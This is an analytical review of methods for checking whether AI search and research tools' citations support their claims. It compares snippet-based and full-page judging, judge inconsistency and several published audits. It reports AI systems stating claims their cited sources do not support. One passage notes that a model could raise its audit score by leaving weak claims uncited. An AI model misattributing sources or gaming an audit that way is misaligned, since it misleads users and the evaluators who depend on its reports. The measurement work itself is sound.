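The automatic method found mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences it sampled from the notes that AI-Q's report writer works from, so the researchers tried giving the report writer raw snippets from the cited pages instead. In a separate experiment, they kept the notes but told the writer not to use information without a citation. Both experiments covered 50 questions.

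| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Raw snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Overall report quality hardly changed. Recall rose by about five points, but each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the gains could be partly chance. The judge compared the reports with the stored text of the cited pages. Snippets therefore seem safer for a writer to work from than another model's notes, even when the judge sees more than the snippet. No version let the writer read the full pages, so we don't know whether those would have been better still.

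### When missing context matters

Even an obvious gap in a text can leave the verdict unchanged. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) argue that when software extracts claims from an answer, the context those claims lose is a problem only if including it would change the verdict.

One of their examples is a claim that "the court" helped secure George W. Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount. The court is unnamed, but only the US Supreme Court fits, so a fact-checker will reach the right verdict anyway. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete but is more likely to mislead. It comes from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker who finds Smith opposing the regulation of AI or healthcare may call the claim false, although that evidence doesn't contradict the original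 sentence.

Their procedure has three steps:

1. A model rewrites the extracted claim with as much of its original context as possible. This gives a short claim and a full claim.
2. A search collects evidence for each version separately.
3. A model decides whether each version has the support of its own evidence. If the short claim does, the model also checks whether the same evidence supports the full claim.

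There are seven possible results. The shares below are for claims that the researchers' own program, Claimify, extracted from Microsoft Copilot's answers. The evidence came from Google searches.

| Result | Short claim has support | Full claim has support | Evidence for the short claim also supports the full one | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No context missing, so no comparison | – | – | 16.3% |
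| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 47.6% |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | 7.9% |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | 5.8% |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | 6.5% |
| 6 | No | Yes | – | 5.0% |
| 7 | No | No | – | 10.8% |

The missing context reverses the verdict only in results 5 and 6. Together they make up 11.5% of claims here, and between 11.5% and 13.5% across four extraction programs and two search engines. Metropolitansky and Larson treat result 4 as harmless because the evidence for the short claim supports both versions, so the search for the full claim simply did worse.

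In result 3, the verdict stays the same but the reason for it may be wrong. A page about a John Miller who designs buildings could support the claim "Miller has been described as an architect", but the original sentence called Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies.

These rates don't measure the effect of missing source text, because both the claim and the evidence change between the two judgements. Each version of the claim gets its own search, so some reversals may simply reflect what the second search found.

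The criterion also works well for sources, and it is easier to apply there because the claim stays the same and no new search is necessary. The missing text mattered if the judge's verdict on the snippet differs from its verdict on the document. By this standard, many of the snippets that GALE's annotators marked as incomplete may have been harmless. The relapse sentence would count as a problem even though it looks complete.

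### The same pairs with both kinds of evidence

A direct measurement would use pairs, each with one claim and one citation. As an invented example, suppose the same judge decides whether the citation supports the claim in each of 400 pairs, first from the snippet and then, in a separate request, from the document. With the snippets, it accepts 300 pairs. With the documents, it rejects 24 of those 300 and accepts 30 of the other 100.

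| | Document verdict: supported | Document verdict: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Snippet verdict: supported** | 276 | 24 | 300 |
| **Snippet verdict: not supported** | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| **Total** | 306 | 94 | 400 |

The choice of evidence changes 54 of the 400 verdicts (13.5%). The support rate rises only from 300/400 (75%) to 306/400 (76.5%), so comparing the rates alone understates the effect of that choice.

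The snippet judge accepted 300 citations, of which 24 (8%) have snippet-only support. It rejected 100, of which 30 (30%) have document-only support. Someone who publishes answers after a snippet check will care most about the 8%, while someone who deletes every sentence that fails the check will care more about the 30%.

Similar support rates can hide disagreement in real data too. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) used two automatic judges to score the same 9,226 claims. Their support rates were 0.51 and 0.52, but they agreed on only 74.9% of the claims. The more than 2,300 disagreements mostly cancelled out, leaving a difference of about one percentage point. The study varied the judge rather than the evidence, but the arithmetic is the same when the evidence varies.

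McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two sets of yes-or-no verdicts on the same items. It ignores the pairs on which the verdicts agree and asks whether the changes lean one way more than chance would explain. If b pairs lose support and c pairs gain it, the usual statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

With b = 24 and c = 30, the statistic is 36 ÷ 54, or about 0.67. This is below the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the data are not good evidence that documents raise or lower the support rate overall. If 12 pairs had lost support and 42 had gained it, the total would still be 54 changes, but the statistic would be 16.7 and the rise in the support rate would be clear.

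The McNemar test compares losses with gains, so its statistic can be small even when context changes many verdicts. Here, 13.5% of verdicts changed in one direction or the other. A confidence interval is more useful for that figure. With 400 independent pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 17%. The true uncertainty is larger because several claims usually come from one answer and may share a source or a mistake. The sample also has to be big enough to contain sufficient examples of the rarer error. If only 2% of pairs had snippet-only support, 400 pairs would contain about eight examples.

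The comparison only works if nothing but the source text changes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) is a good model for the rest of the design, although it studies whether citations are real, not whether they support a claim. The researchers had 500 previously judged citations judged again from byte-identical prompt files and kept both verdicts, so they could see which labels changed. Most changes involved the label "unverifiable", and the division between real and fabricated citations stayed fairly stable. A study of snippets and documents should likewise report every change of label, because a change from "partial" to "supported" is less serious than one from "supported" to "contradicted".

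The snippets should be the ones that the citation system showed to its writer or its users. Cutting them at random, or at a fixed length as Cochran did, would measure a different problem. Researchers also need to save the documents, since web pages change, and to report how many they could not get, because a result that leaves those out covers only sources that are easy to open. Sadeghi and colleagues, for example, obtained the full text of 333 of 412 cited papers (81%).

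### Allowing for a judge that contradicts itself

Some of the 54 changes would have happened even if the judge had read the same text twice. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran the same method twice on the larger collections, 32 of 293 verdicts (11%) changed, although the judge received an identical request for all but one of the claims. In their repeat test on the small collections, 20 of 293 verdicts changed. Of the 32 changes, 10 went from right to wrong, 11 from wrong to right, and 11 from one wrong answer to another. The number of correct verdicts rose only from 151 to 152, and McNemar's test gave no evidence of a difference (p = 1.000).

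A paired study can measure this noise by having the judge read each snippet twice and each document twice. Let r be the share of verdicts that change when the text stays the same, d the share that change between snippet and document, and t the share that would change if the judge were perfectly consistent. A change shows up in the data if context really alters the verdict and noise doesn't hide it, or if context makes no difference and noise creates a change:

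d = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)r

Solving for t gives

t = (d − r) ÷ (1 − 2r)

In the invented study, d is 0.135. If 16 of the 400 verdicts change on a second reading of the same text, r is 0.04. Then t is 0.095 ÷ 0.92, or 10.3%, and context accounts for about 41 changes. If r were 0.11, as in the run by Pavlíček and colleagues, t would be only about 3%, and most of the apparent effect of context would come from the judge's inconsistency on the same text.

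The noise matters most for the smaller of the two errors. When a judge reads the same text twice, its verdict should change from supported to unsupported about as often as the reverse, so the 16 noisy changes would include roughly eight of each. Subtracting these leaves 16 pairs that lose support and 22 that gain it. The estimate of snippet-only support falls by a third, from 6% of all pairs to 4%. The total is 38 changes rather than 41 because this simple subtraction doesn't restore the real changes that noise concealed.

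The formula applies to two-way verdicts and assumes that noise is equally common with snippets and documents, and equally likely for every claim. Either assumption could be wrong. A judge's verdict probably changes most often on borderline claims, which may also be the ones that extra context affects. The researchers can rely less on the formula by having the judge read each text five times and using the majority verdict, but this takes much more computation, especially for long documents.

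A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, and its document verdict is not necessarily the right one. The tests on long inputs showed that a judge may miss a sentence deep in a document that it would have noticed in a snippet. People would need to read the sources for the 54 changed pairs without knowing which verdict came from which text. They should also check a sample of the 346 unchanged pairs, where the judge may have made the same mistake twice. If some of the 24 documents turn out to support their claims, those pairs should be counted as reading errors by the judge, not as snippet-only support.

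## What audits of AI search and research tools checked

The best-known audits of commercial AI search tools each judge citations against only one unit of evidence, such as a snippet or the full document, so they can't show how often a verdict would change with more or less of the source. Their methods do show in which direction the choice of evidence could have skewed the results.

### Readers with the cited pages open

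The 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. They collected answers from four search engines in February and March 2023, using 1,450 queries that ranged from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four crowd workers judged the answers against the cited web pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence (precision).

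| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat greatly lowers the average recall, which is 65.0% for the other three engines. Many of YouChat's sentences had no citation, and a sentence without one fails no matter how much source text the judge reads.

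Bing Chat had the highest precision and copied or paraphrased its sources most closely. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but the sentences didn't answer the question. A copied sentence is easy to find on the cited page, and the annotators worked quickly, so they may often have read no further. Bing Chat's precision figure is therefore the most likely of the four to include citations supported only at the snippet level.

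Average recall also varied by question type. It was 63.4% for Google queries with a short factual answer and 44.3% for the essay questions, with the same engines and scoring rules.

### Google AI Overviews judged from whole pages

Google places generated summaries called AI Overviews above its search results, and more than two billion people see them. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 7,583 (13.7%) returned an overview. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a model from xAI, split the overviews into atomic claims and judged 98,020 of those claims.

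For each overview, the judge received the list of claims and the main text of the cited pages. It also received the fragments that Google's links highlight on those pages, but only to help it find the passage Google meant to cite. It gave each claim one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The cited text directly supports the claim | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited text supports the claim in broader or less precise terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
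| Ambiguous | The cited sources conflict about the claim | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited source contradicts the claim | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | The cited text does not mention the claim | 6,840 | 7.0% |

The audit counts Clear and Vague claims as consistent with the sources (89.0%) and the rest as inconsistent (11.0%). The 11.0% combines two very different findings. One is that, for 4.1% of claims, the judge found text that contradicts the claim or sources that disagree about it. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

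For the other 7.0%, the judge found nothing relevant. For instance, one overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, but the cited pages listed only other sellers. This verdict depends heavily on whether the researchers collected the right text.

The Vague label is lenient. In one example from the judge's instructions, the claim is that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera, but the source mentions only "several hardware upgrades" to Apple's latest phone. The instructions label this claim Vague, so it counts as consistent, though it would fail the "According to" test because the source doesn't mention the camera. If every Vague claim counted as inconsistent, the inconsistent share would rise to 15.4%.

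The judge also accepted support from any page the overview cited, and the median overview cited eight. A claim could therefore pass even if the page linked beside it didn't support it, as long as another cited page did. The 89.0% measures how well overviews match their sources as a group, so it is not comparable to citation precision.

Pooling the sources can also count against a claim. An overview described *Good Grief* as Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a feature director. One source dated the film to 2023 and another to 2024, so the label was Ambiguous. A judge given only the second source would probably have chosen Clear. Pooling also makes the input long. A single request could contain eight articles and a dozen claims, and models tend to overlook evidence in long inputs, which would increase the number of claims labeled Omitted.

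Although the audit uses whole pages, it doesn't count support found only in a snippet. The judge's instructions reserve the label "Ambiguous" for disagreement between sources and include no label for a page that states something and later withdraws it.

### Pages that the judge never received

The judge received only the visible part, usually the headline and opening paragraphs, of 262 paywalled pages (fewer than 1% of the total). This may have caused some claims to be labelled Omitted, but there are too few such pages to change the overall rate much.

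Social media is a bigger gap, because the researchers did not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up 14.2% of all references. Of the 9,449 claims labelled Incorrect or Omitted, 5,658 (59.9%) came from overviews that cited at least one such page. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery calculate that if the missing pages supported all of these claims, the inconsistent rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

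Under the audit's definitions, that adjustment is too large. If one source contradicts a claim and an uncollected video supports it, the label should change from Incorrect to Ambiguous, which still counts as inconsistent. Only Omitted claims could become consistent. About 61.8% of them, or roughly 4,230, came from overviews with a missing social media page. Moving all of these to the consistent group lowers the inconsistency rate to about 6.7%. The missing pages could also contradict claims that the judge labelled Clear, which would raise the rate.

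The 59.9% figure is also weak evidence that missing pages caused the failures. If social media links were spread evenly, with eight references per overview, about 70% of overviews would contain at least one. The links are probably spread less evenly, so a better test would be to count how many of the *supported* claims came from overviews with a missing page.

Some claims were wrongly counted as failures because the crawler read the page hours or days after Google had written the overview. Only 48.2% of claims in the Climate category were consistent, largely because weather pages had changed in the meantime.

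According to their university, WashU (2026), the researchers regard 11% as an upper limit because some social media pages were missing and some pages change. That is reasonable for those two problems, but the Vague label and the pooled sources both make the rate lower than a stricter check of each citation would. The share of faulty citations could therefore be above 11%.

### What the human validators saw

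Two annotators checked 100 of the judge's verdicts, 20 for each label. After they settled their disagreements, their labels matched the judge's in 98 cases. In the other two, one Clear and one Vague, the judge's label was too favorable.

The annotators worked from the "matched references", the pages the judge had listed as relevant to each claim. For a Clear verdict, they could check whether those pages supported the claim, but they might not have seen another cited page that contradicted it. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that the judge interprets pages correctly than that it selects the right ones.

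For Omitted claims, the judge's instructions require the list of matched references to be empty. The paper doesn't explain what the annotators read in those 20 cases. If they had all the cited pages, their perfect agreement suggests that the judge rarely overlooks support, but if they had only the empty list, they had no basis for disagreeing. The validation is therefore least certain for Omitted claims, which make up the largest part of the 11.0%.

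The one error among the 20 Clear verdicts could also matter, because so many claims have that label. A 5% error rate would affect about 4,100 of them, more than all the Incorrect and Ambiguous claims combined. However, 20 verdicts are far too few to estimate the rate, and the total wouldn't change if the right label was Vague.

In a separate check of 100 overviews, annotators found 273 facts that the audit's software had failed to extract, about a sixth of the total.

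### The same product judged from highlighted fragments

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how the AI company Oumi audited AI Overviews at the request of *The New York Times*. Oumi drew its queries from SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions written by OpenAI. It took only the highlighted fragments from the cited pages, and left out any overview with a citation for which it couldn't find a fragment.

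The main results cover 1,609 overviews and 4,876 claims from early 2026. Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, classified 67% of the claims as supported by the sources. Only 39% of the overviews answered the question correctly and had support for every claim.

About a third of claims failed when the judge used fragments, compared with 11.0% when Grok used full pages. Shorter evidence probably explains part of the gap, since a fragment can omit a name or date that appears elsewhere on the page. But the audits also used different questions and judges, and Oumi's overviews averaged about three claims each, compared with 13 in the other audit. We can't tell how much of the gap comes from each difference. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected both the fragments and the pages, so someone could test the effect of shorter evidence by judging their claims again from the fragments alone.

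Using fragments also complicates Oumi's comparison of two Google models. On 158 questions, the share of overviews that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% with Gemini 2 to 38% with Gemini 3, while the share that were correct but had at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. Webb acknowledges that Google's system may use text outside the fragments. If Gemini 3 does this more than Gemini 2 did, support measured from fragments would fall even if support from the full pages stayed the same.

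*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the *Times* article, reports that 37% and 56% of *correct answers* lacked full support. In Oumi's account, these are shares of all 158 overviews, including the wrong ones. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%.

In one example from the article, an overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, although the museum opened in 1986. One of the overview's three sources was a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A fragment of that page containing only 1987 would be misleading support for the claim, because the full page leaves the date unresolved.

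Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches. Errors in the answer key could affect Oumi's finding that 91% of overviews were correct, but not the 67% support rate, which doesn't depend on the key. The objection about unrealistic questions applies to both figures.

### Each statement against each page

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models as research agents on 130 questions. Their software paired each sentence in a report with its citations and fetched the cited pages. It then checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

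For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. The 11 proprietary models also cited relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but their factual support scores ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. The "39–77%" in the paper's summary covers only these 11 models. The three open models scored 24.4%, 34.3% and 51.4%.

The judge of relevance received at most 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The paper gives no limit for the judge of factual support and says only that this judge compared the sentence with the retrieved source. If the same limit applied, any evidence beyond the first 5,000 characters would have counted as missing. Cochran's accidental cut shows how much such a limit could matter.

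Other rules may also have lowered the scores. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, some of which may not be based on the cited page. The judge reads each sentence without the rest of the report, so if the sentence is "It rose by 12% the next year", the judge can't tell what rose. A sentence scores zero whether the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain, so the results don't show how often models misrepresent a source.

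Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could use its tools, such as web search. When they raised the limit from 2 uses to 150, factual support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that too much information makes it harder for models to write accurately. Another possible explanation is that an agent that reads more pages may write more sentences that combine several of them. Those sentences would score lower in this audit because it compares them with one page at a time.

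*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) checked each statement against every source that a tool listed, including sources the statement didn't cite. The researchers put 303 questions to nine versions of commercial search and research tools and reported results as of August 2025. A language model judged about 80,000 pairs of statements and pages, using the full extracted text of each page. About 15% of web addresses returned an error, and the researchers left those pages out.

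Checking every statement against every listed source made it possible to distinguish inaccurate citations from unsupported statements. *Citation accuracy* is the share of citations in which the cited page supports the statement. The rate of *unsupported statements* is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports. If a tool attaches the wrong source to a statement but lists the right one elsewhere, its citation accuracy falls but the statement still counts as supported.

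| Tool | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

Some of these figures need caution. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table but 40.3% in its text. Perplexity's two results are also hard to reconcile. Its average answer had about six citations, so 58% accuracy implies three or four accurate ones. But the average answer had only about seven relevant statements, and if 97.5% of those lacked support, only one answer in six would contain a supported relevant statement. For both results to hold, nearly all the accurate citations would have to belong to statements classed as irrelevant, although the judge's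 instructions describe cited sentences as almost always relevant.

When the judge read full pages, its verdicts on 100 pairs had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels, which Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. The judge could answer "full", "partial" or "none", but the final data contain only yes or no, and Venkit and colleagues don't specify how they counted partial support. The missing pages can also raise the rate of unsupported statements, because some of them may have contained the only support for a statement.

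SourceCheckup, published in a journal in 2025, applies a similar check to medical answers. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an earlier version that tested five models on 1,200 questions. GPT-4 judged more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, and agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other. A statement passed if at least one source in the same response supported it. About 30% of statements from the best system, GPT-4 with web search, failed.

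Stanford HAI doesn't specify how much of each page GPT-4 read. In one of its examples, a response recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction, but the cited source covered only biphasic devices, which send it both ways. A judge has to read the whole page to establish that it never mentions monophasic devices.

### Why the headline rates cannot be ranked

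The audits differ in what they count as well as in how much of the source they show the judge.

| Audit | What it counts | Source text | Where support can come from | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentences | Cited web pages | All the sentence's citations together | 51.5% |
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Atomic claims | Main text of cited pages, without social media | Any source the overview cites | 89.0% |
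| Webb | Claims | Highlighted fragments | The overview's cited sources | 67% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Pairs of sentences and citations | Retrieved pages, length not given | One cited page at a time | 39–77% for proprietary models |
| Venkit and colleagues | Citations | Full extracted pages | The cited page alone | 31–79% for the tools in the table above |
| SourceCheckup (Stanford HAI) | Statements | Length not given | Any one source in the response | About 70% for GPT-4 with web search |

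AI search tools probably improved between 2023 and 2026, but the rise from 51.5% to 89.0% in the last column can't show by how much, because the audits judged citations differently. The earlier sentence about two benefits of cycling, which cites one page for each benefit, would pass in the 2023 audit, which takes the pages together. The AI Overviews audit would split it into two claims, and both would pass. In *Cited but Not Verified*, a strict judge would reject the sentence twice, once for each page. The scores would be 100%, 100% and 0%, even if all three judges read both pages in full and understood them perfectly.

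The 2023 audit counts uncited sentences as failures, whereas *Cited but Not Verified* scores only sentences to which it can assign a citation. A model could therefore score higher in the newer audit by leaving its weakest claims uncited.

The error rate also depends on whether an audit counts claims or whole responses. In the AI Overviews audit, 11.0% of claims were inconsistent, but 58.1% of overviews contained at least one such claim. These two rates are easy to confuse. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite the 2025 SourceCheckup paper as finding that 50% to 90% of *statements* lacked full support. In Stanford HAI's account of the earlier version, similar figures apply to whole *responses*. Nearly half of the responses from GPT-4 with web search contained an unsupported statement, as did about 90% of Gemini Pro's.

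Some audits don't use the cited page as evidence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* compares most of what each agent writes with the material that agent received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that writes the final report made mistakes in 30.9% of its sampled sentences, and 84.7% of the errors in final reports originated with that agent. This comparison helps developers find the faulty part of the system. But if an earlier agent's note omits an important condition, the report writer can repeat the note accurately and still pass, so the 30.9% doesn't estimate the share of sentences that the cited pages fail to support.

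Comparing tools within one audit is safer than comparing them across audits, because the same rules apply to every tool, but the choice of evidence unit can still favour some of them. If a judge reads only the start of each page, a model that cites long reports will have more of its citations wrongly marked as unsupported than one that cites short news stories. Cochran's shortened passages put two systems in the wrong order for much the same reason. An auditor could check for this before publishing a ranking by rejudging a sample of each tool's citations against the full pages.

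## Ways to keep the context a judge needs

Judging every citation against its full document takes far more time or computation than judging snippets, and models can overlook details in long texts. Several methods that need less of either give the judge part of the context that snippets leave out.

| Remedy | What it repairs | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add neighbouring sentences | Pronouns, linking words, corrections in the next sentence | Conditions and corrections further away | A few times more text per snippet |
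| Attach title, date and section heading | The page's subject, its date, some signs that the author is reporting another view | References to anyone but the main subject | A few dozen words |
| Rewrite the snippet to stand alone | Pronouns, partial names, missing places and times | Later retractions | A model must read the document, and may add errors |
| Cite a paragraph instead of a sentence | Links between nearby sentences | Distant text | More for readers to check |
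| Search the document for limits and contradictions | Distant exceptions and retractions | Passages that the search doesn't recognise | A search of the full text and a few more passages |
| Judge the snippet first, then open the document if it fails | Document-only support | Snippet-only support | Depends on how many documents the judge opens |

### Neighbouring sentences, titles and dates

A sentence or two on either side of the snippet often gives the judge enough context. Those sentences would supply the name of the Millbrook tram line and the correction about the Busby sisters.

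Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, asked annotators to rewrite Wikipedia sentences so that each could stand alone. In a pilot, the annotators needed the full page for 10–20% of sentences. The rest presumably needed nothing beyond the paragraph, page title and headings. The average paragraph had about 700 characters and the average sentence about 160, so a judge given the paragraph instead of the sentence reads four to five times as much text. The share that needs the full page is probably higher outside Wikipedia, because they found news and literary writing much harder to separate from its context. The annotators also only had to understand each sentence, not check whether later text on the page retracted it.

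They found the page title crucial for rewriting, and section headings often necessary. Both are easy to attach to a snippet. A title can supply the name that a phrase such as "the event" leaves out, and a heading such as "Previous trials" would show a judge that the sentence about relapses doesn't describe the paper's own result. A publication date helps with words like "now" and "last year", but it doesn't show when an event happened if the page gives no date for it.

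A page's title can also mislead. The automatic rewriter that Choi and colleagues built relied heavily on titles and sometimes failed to clarify names other than the main subject's. A judge could similarly assume that "he" on a page about George Harrison means Harrison when it means Ringo Starr.

### Rewriting the snippet

*Decontextualisation* adds the missing context to the sentence itself. Choi and colleagues define a rewrite as valid if a reader can interpret it with no context, and if it is true under the same conditions as the original sentence is when read after the sentences that precede it.

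A sentence can be rewritten to include the context it needs to be understood alone. One Wikipedia page says of Croatia's footballers, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". The rewritten sentence replaces "Their" with "The Croatia national football team's" and adds "in the FIFA World Cup". Annotators could also complete partial names, add a time or place, and delete linking words such as "therefore". Deleting a linking word prevents it from being connected to the wrong sentence but doesn't restore the reason it referred to.

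Of the 11,290 sentences in the training data, 31% needed no change, 60% needed small edits, and annotators considered 9% impossible to rewrite that way. One of these says that the ratios for metals "are even greater", which continues a comparison about melting ice. The sample favoured sentences that were easy to rewrite, so the impossible share would probably be larger in other kinds of text. The best automatic rewriter of 2021 supplied the right context in 67.5% of 100 test sentences, compared with 78.5% for the annotators.

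The definition limits what a rewrite can repair. The context c contains only earlier sentences, so a valid rewrite of "And the tree was happy" need not mention that the next line is "But not really." The definition also covers only what a sentence states, so a rewrite cannot correct a false impression created by a selection of accurate sentences. Phrases such as "thus far" stay unchanged, and the judge still needs the date because their meaning depends on when the author wrote them.

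### How much context to add

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, studied how much context to add when rewriting claims, rather than snippets. One of their examples is a claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Her name alone may not identify her, but "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" does. Adding her date of birth and her club would also identify her, but a source would then have to confirm both. Gunjal and Durrett therefore prefer the rewrite that the most documents would support, among those that make the claim clear.

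To measure the harm from adding too much context, they rewrote claims from 812 examples with two different prompts. A model then wrote articles that supported the original facts but left out a detail the rewrite had added. For example, an article might confirm that an album came out in 2018 without saying that it was a compilation. Depending on the prompt, 1.7% or 9.6% of the claims lost their support because of an unnecessary detail. But on 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else, the checker's accuracy rose from 68.7% with the bare claims to 73.4–76.2% with rewritten ones.

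In a snippet, an unnecessary detail causes the opposite error. It gives the judge more evidence, so a bad citation may pass.

### PrimeFacts and the risk of invented details

*From Articles to Premises* uses language models to rewrite evidence. Its dataset, PrimeFacts, covers 13,106 articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, with 49,718 links that mark sentences based on an outside source. A model receives the whole article, the claim that the article checks, and the position of one linked sentence, then rewrites that sentence to stand alone. In the paper's example, "He took office in 2019" might become "Volodymyr Zelenskyy took office as President of Ukraine in May 2019".

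The rewritten sentences were easier to find. In one test, software used each claim as a query to find sentences from the matching article. A search scored 1 if the first result was right, 1/2 if the first right result came second, and so on. The average was 0.43 with the original sentences and 0.46–0.59 with the rewrites, depending on which of six models had written them. The rewrites also helped models predict whether PolitiFact had rated a claim true or false, raising the average F1 score for the two ratings by 4 to 7 points for every model.

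These gains may not carry over fully to citation checks. The rewriting model was given the claim and could have reused its wording, which would help a search that matches words. The second test also checks whether a claim is true, not whether a particular page supports it.

The bigger danger for a citation judge is an added detail that didn't come from the source. The rewritten sentence about Zelenskyy includes "May", which the original sentence doesn't. The rewrite is still faithful if the month appears elsewhere in the article. But the month could be correct and come only from the model's training data. A judge who sees only the rewrite would then accept a citation for "May 2019" to an article that gives only the year.

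The paper's automatic faithfulness score can't detect this. It multiplies two numbers for each rewrite and then averages the results:

score = E × (1 − O)

E is the probability that the rewrite entails the original sentence, and O is the share of the rewrite's words that also occur in the original. The Zelenskyy rewrite has 11 words, 4 of them from the original, so O is 0.36. If E is 1, the score is 0.64. The score can detect when a rewrite loses information, but it can't detect details the model invented. If the model had written "June" instead, the score would be the same, because taking office in June 2019 also entails taking office in 2019.

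Two annotators read 100 of the rewrites by the largest model, Qwen3-235B, and the paper reports no factual inconsistencies among them. But their task was to rate whether each sentence stood alone and to label its type. Even if a thorough check found no errors in 100 rewrites, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

A better test would check whether the whole document supports the rewrite and record where each added detail came from. *LAQuer* (2025) does something similar for parts of generated answers. When a rewrite takes the name "Brett Kavanaugh" from another sentence, the method also includes that sentence's source text. A judge should also see the original snippet next to the rewrite. In the test of Nvidia's AI-Q, raw snippets seemed to work slightly better for the report writer than another model's notes.

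Rewriting also takes more computation than the short result suggests. If a model reads the whole article to rewrite one sentence, it processes about as much text as a judge reading it to check one claim. That makes more sense when many claims will reuse the same sentence, as is intended in PrimeFacts.

### Citing larger units

A longer citation can include the surrounding text verbatim. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested citations of different lengths with four open models of 8, 20, 70 and 120 billion parameters. The models answered 585 questions of four kinds: questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, summaries of government reports, factual questions about professional documents, and general questions like those people ask a chatbot. The models always received the whole document, divided into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4,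 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and cited the chunks by number.

In one example, about a nobleman named Alberic III, the model was given single-sentence chunks and answered correctly, but it cited only the sentence that names him. The relationship in the answer depended on the sentences next to it, so a judge who read only the cited sentence would find no support for the answer. With larger chunks, all three sentences were in one chunk, and citing that one chunk supported the answer.

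An automatic judge scored each statement's citations. Precision was the share of cited chunks that contained relevant information, and recall measured whether the chunks together supported the statement fully, partly or not at all. Wang and colleagues combined the two into F1 and compared only statements that cited a similar total number of sentences. F1 was usually highest with chunks of four to eight sentences. Chunk size made little difference to whether the answers were correct.

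According to the paper's summary, enforcing fine-grained citation degrades attribution quality by 16–276%. The figures can exceed 100% because they measure the gain from the smallest chunk size to the best one, rather than the loss from the best score. Both ends of the range come from the 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.3.

| Statements compared | F1, smallest chunks | F1, best chunks | Gain from smallest to best | Loss from best to smallest |
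|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 2–3 sentences cited | 0.506 | 0.588 | 16% | 14% |
| Chatbot questions, 16–31 sentences cited | 0.129 | 0.485 | 276% | 73% |

The smallest chunks in the second row have two sentences, not one, so the most dramatic figure isn't about single-sentence citation at all.

The way the study measures precision also favours large chunks, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model cites 16 consecutive sentences, four of which are relevant and together fully support the claim. Cited separately, the 16 sentences have a precision of 4/16 and an F1 of 0.4, but cited as a single chunk they have a precision of 1/1 and an F1 of 1, a 150% increase in F1 for identical evidence. Wang and colleagues reply that a model that could identify its evidence precisely would have cited only the four relevant sentences.

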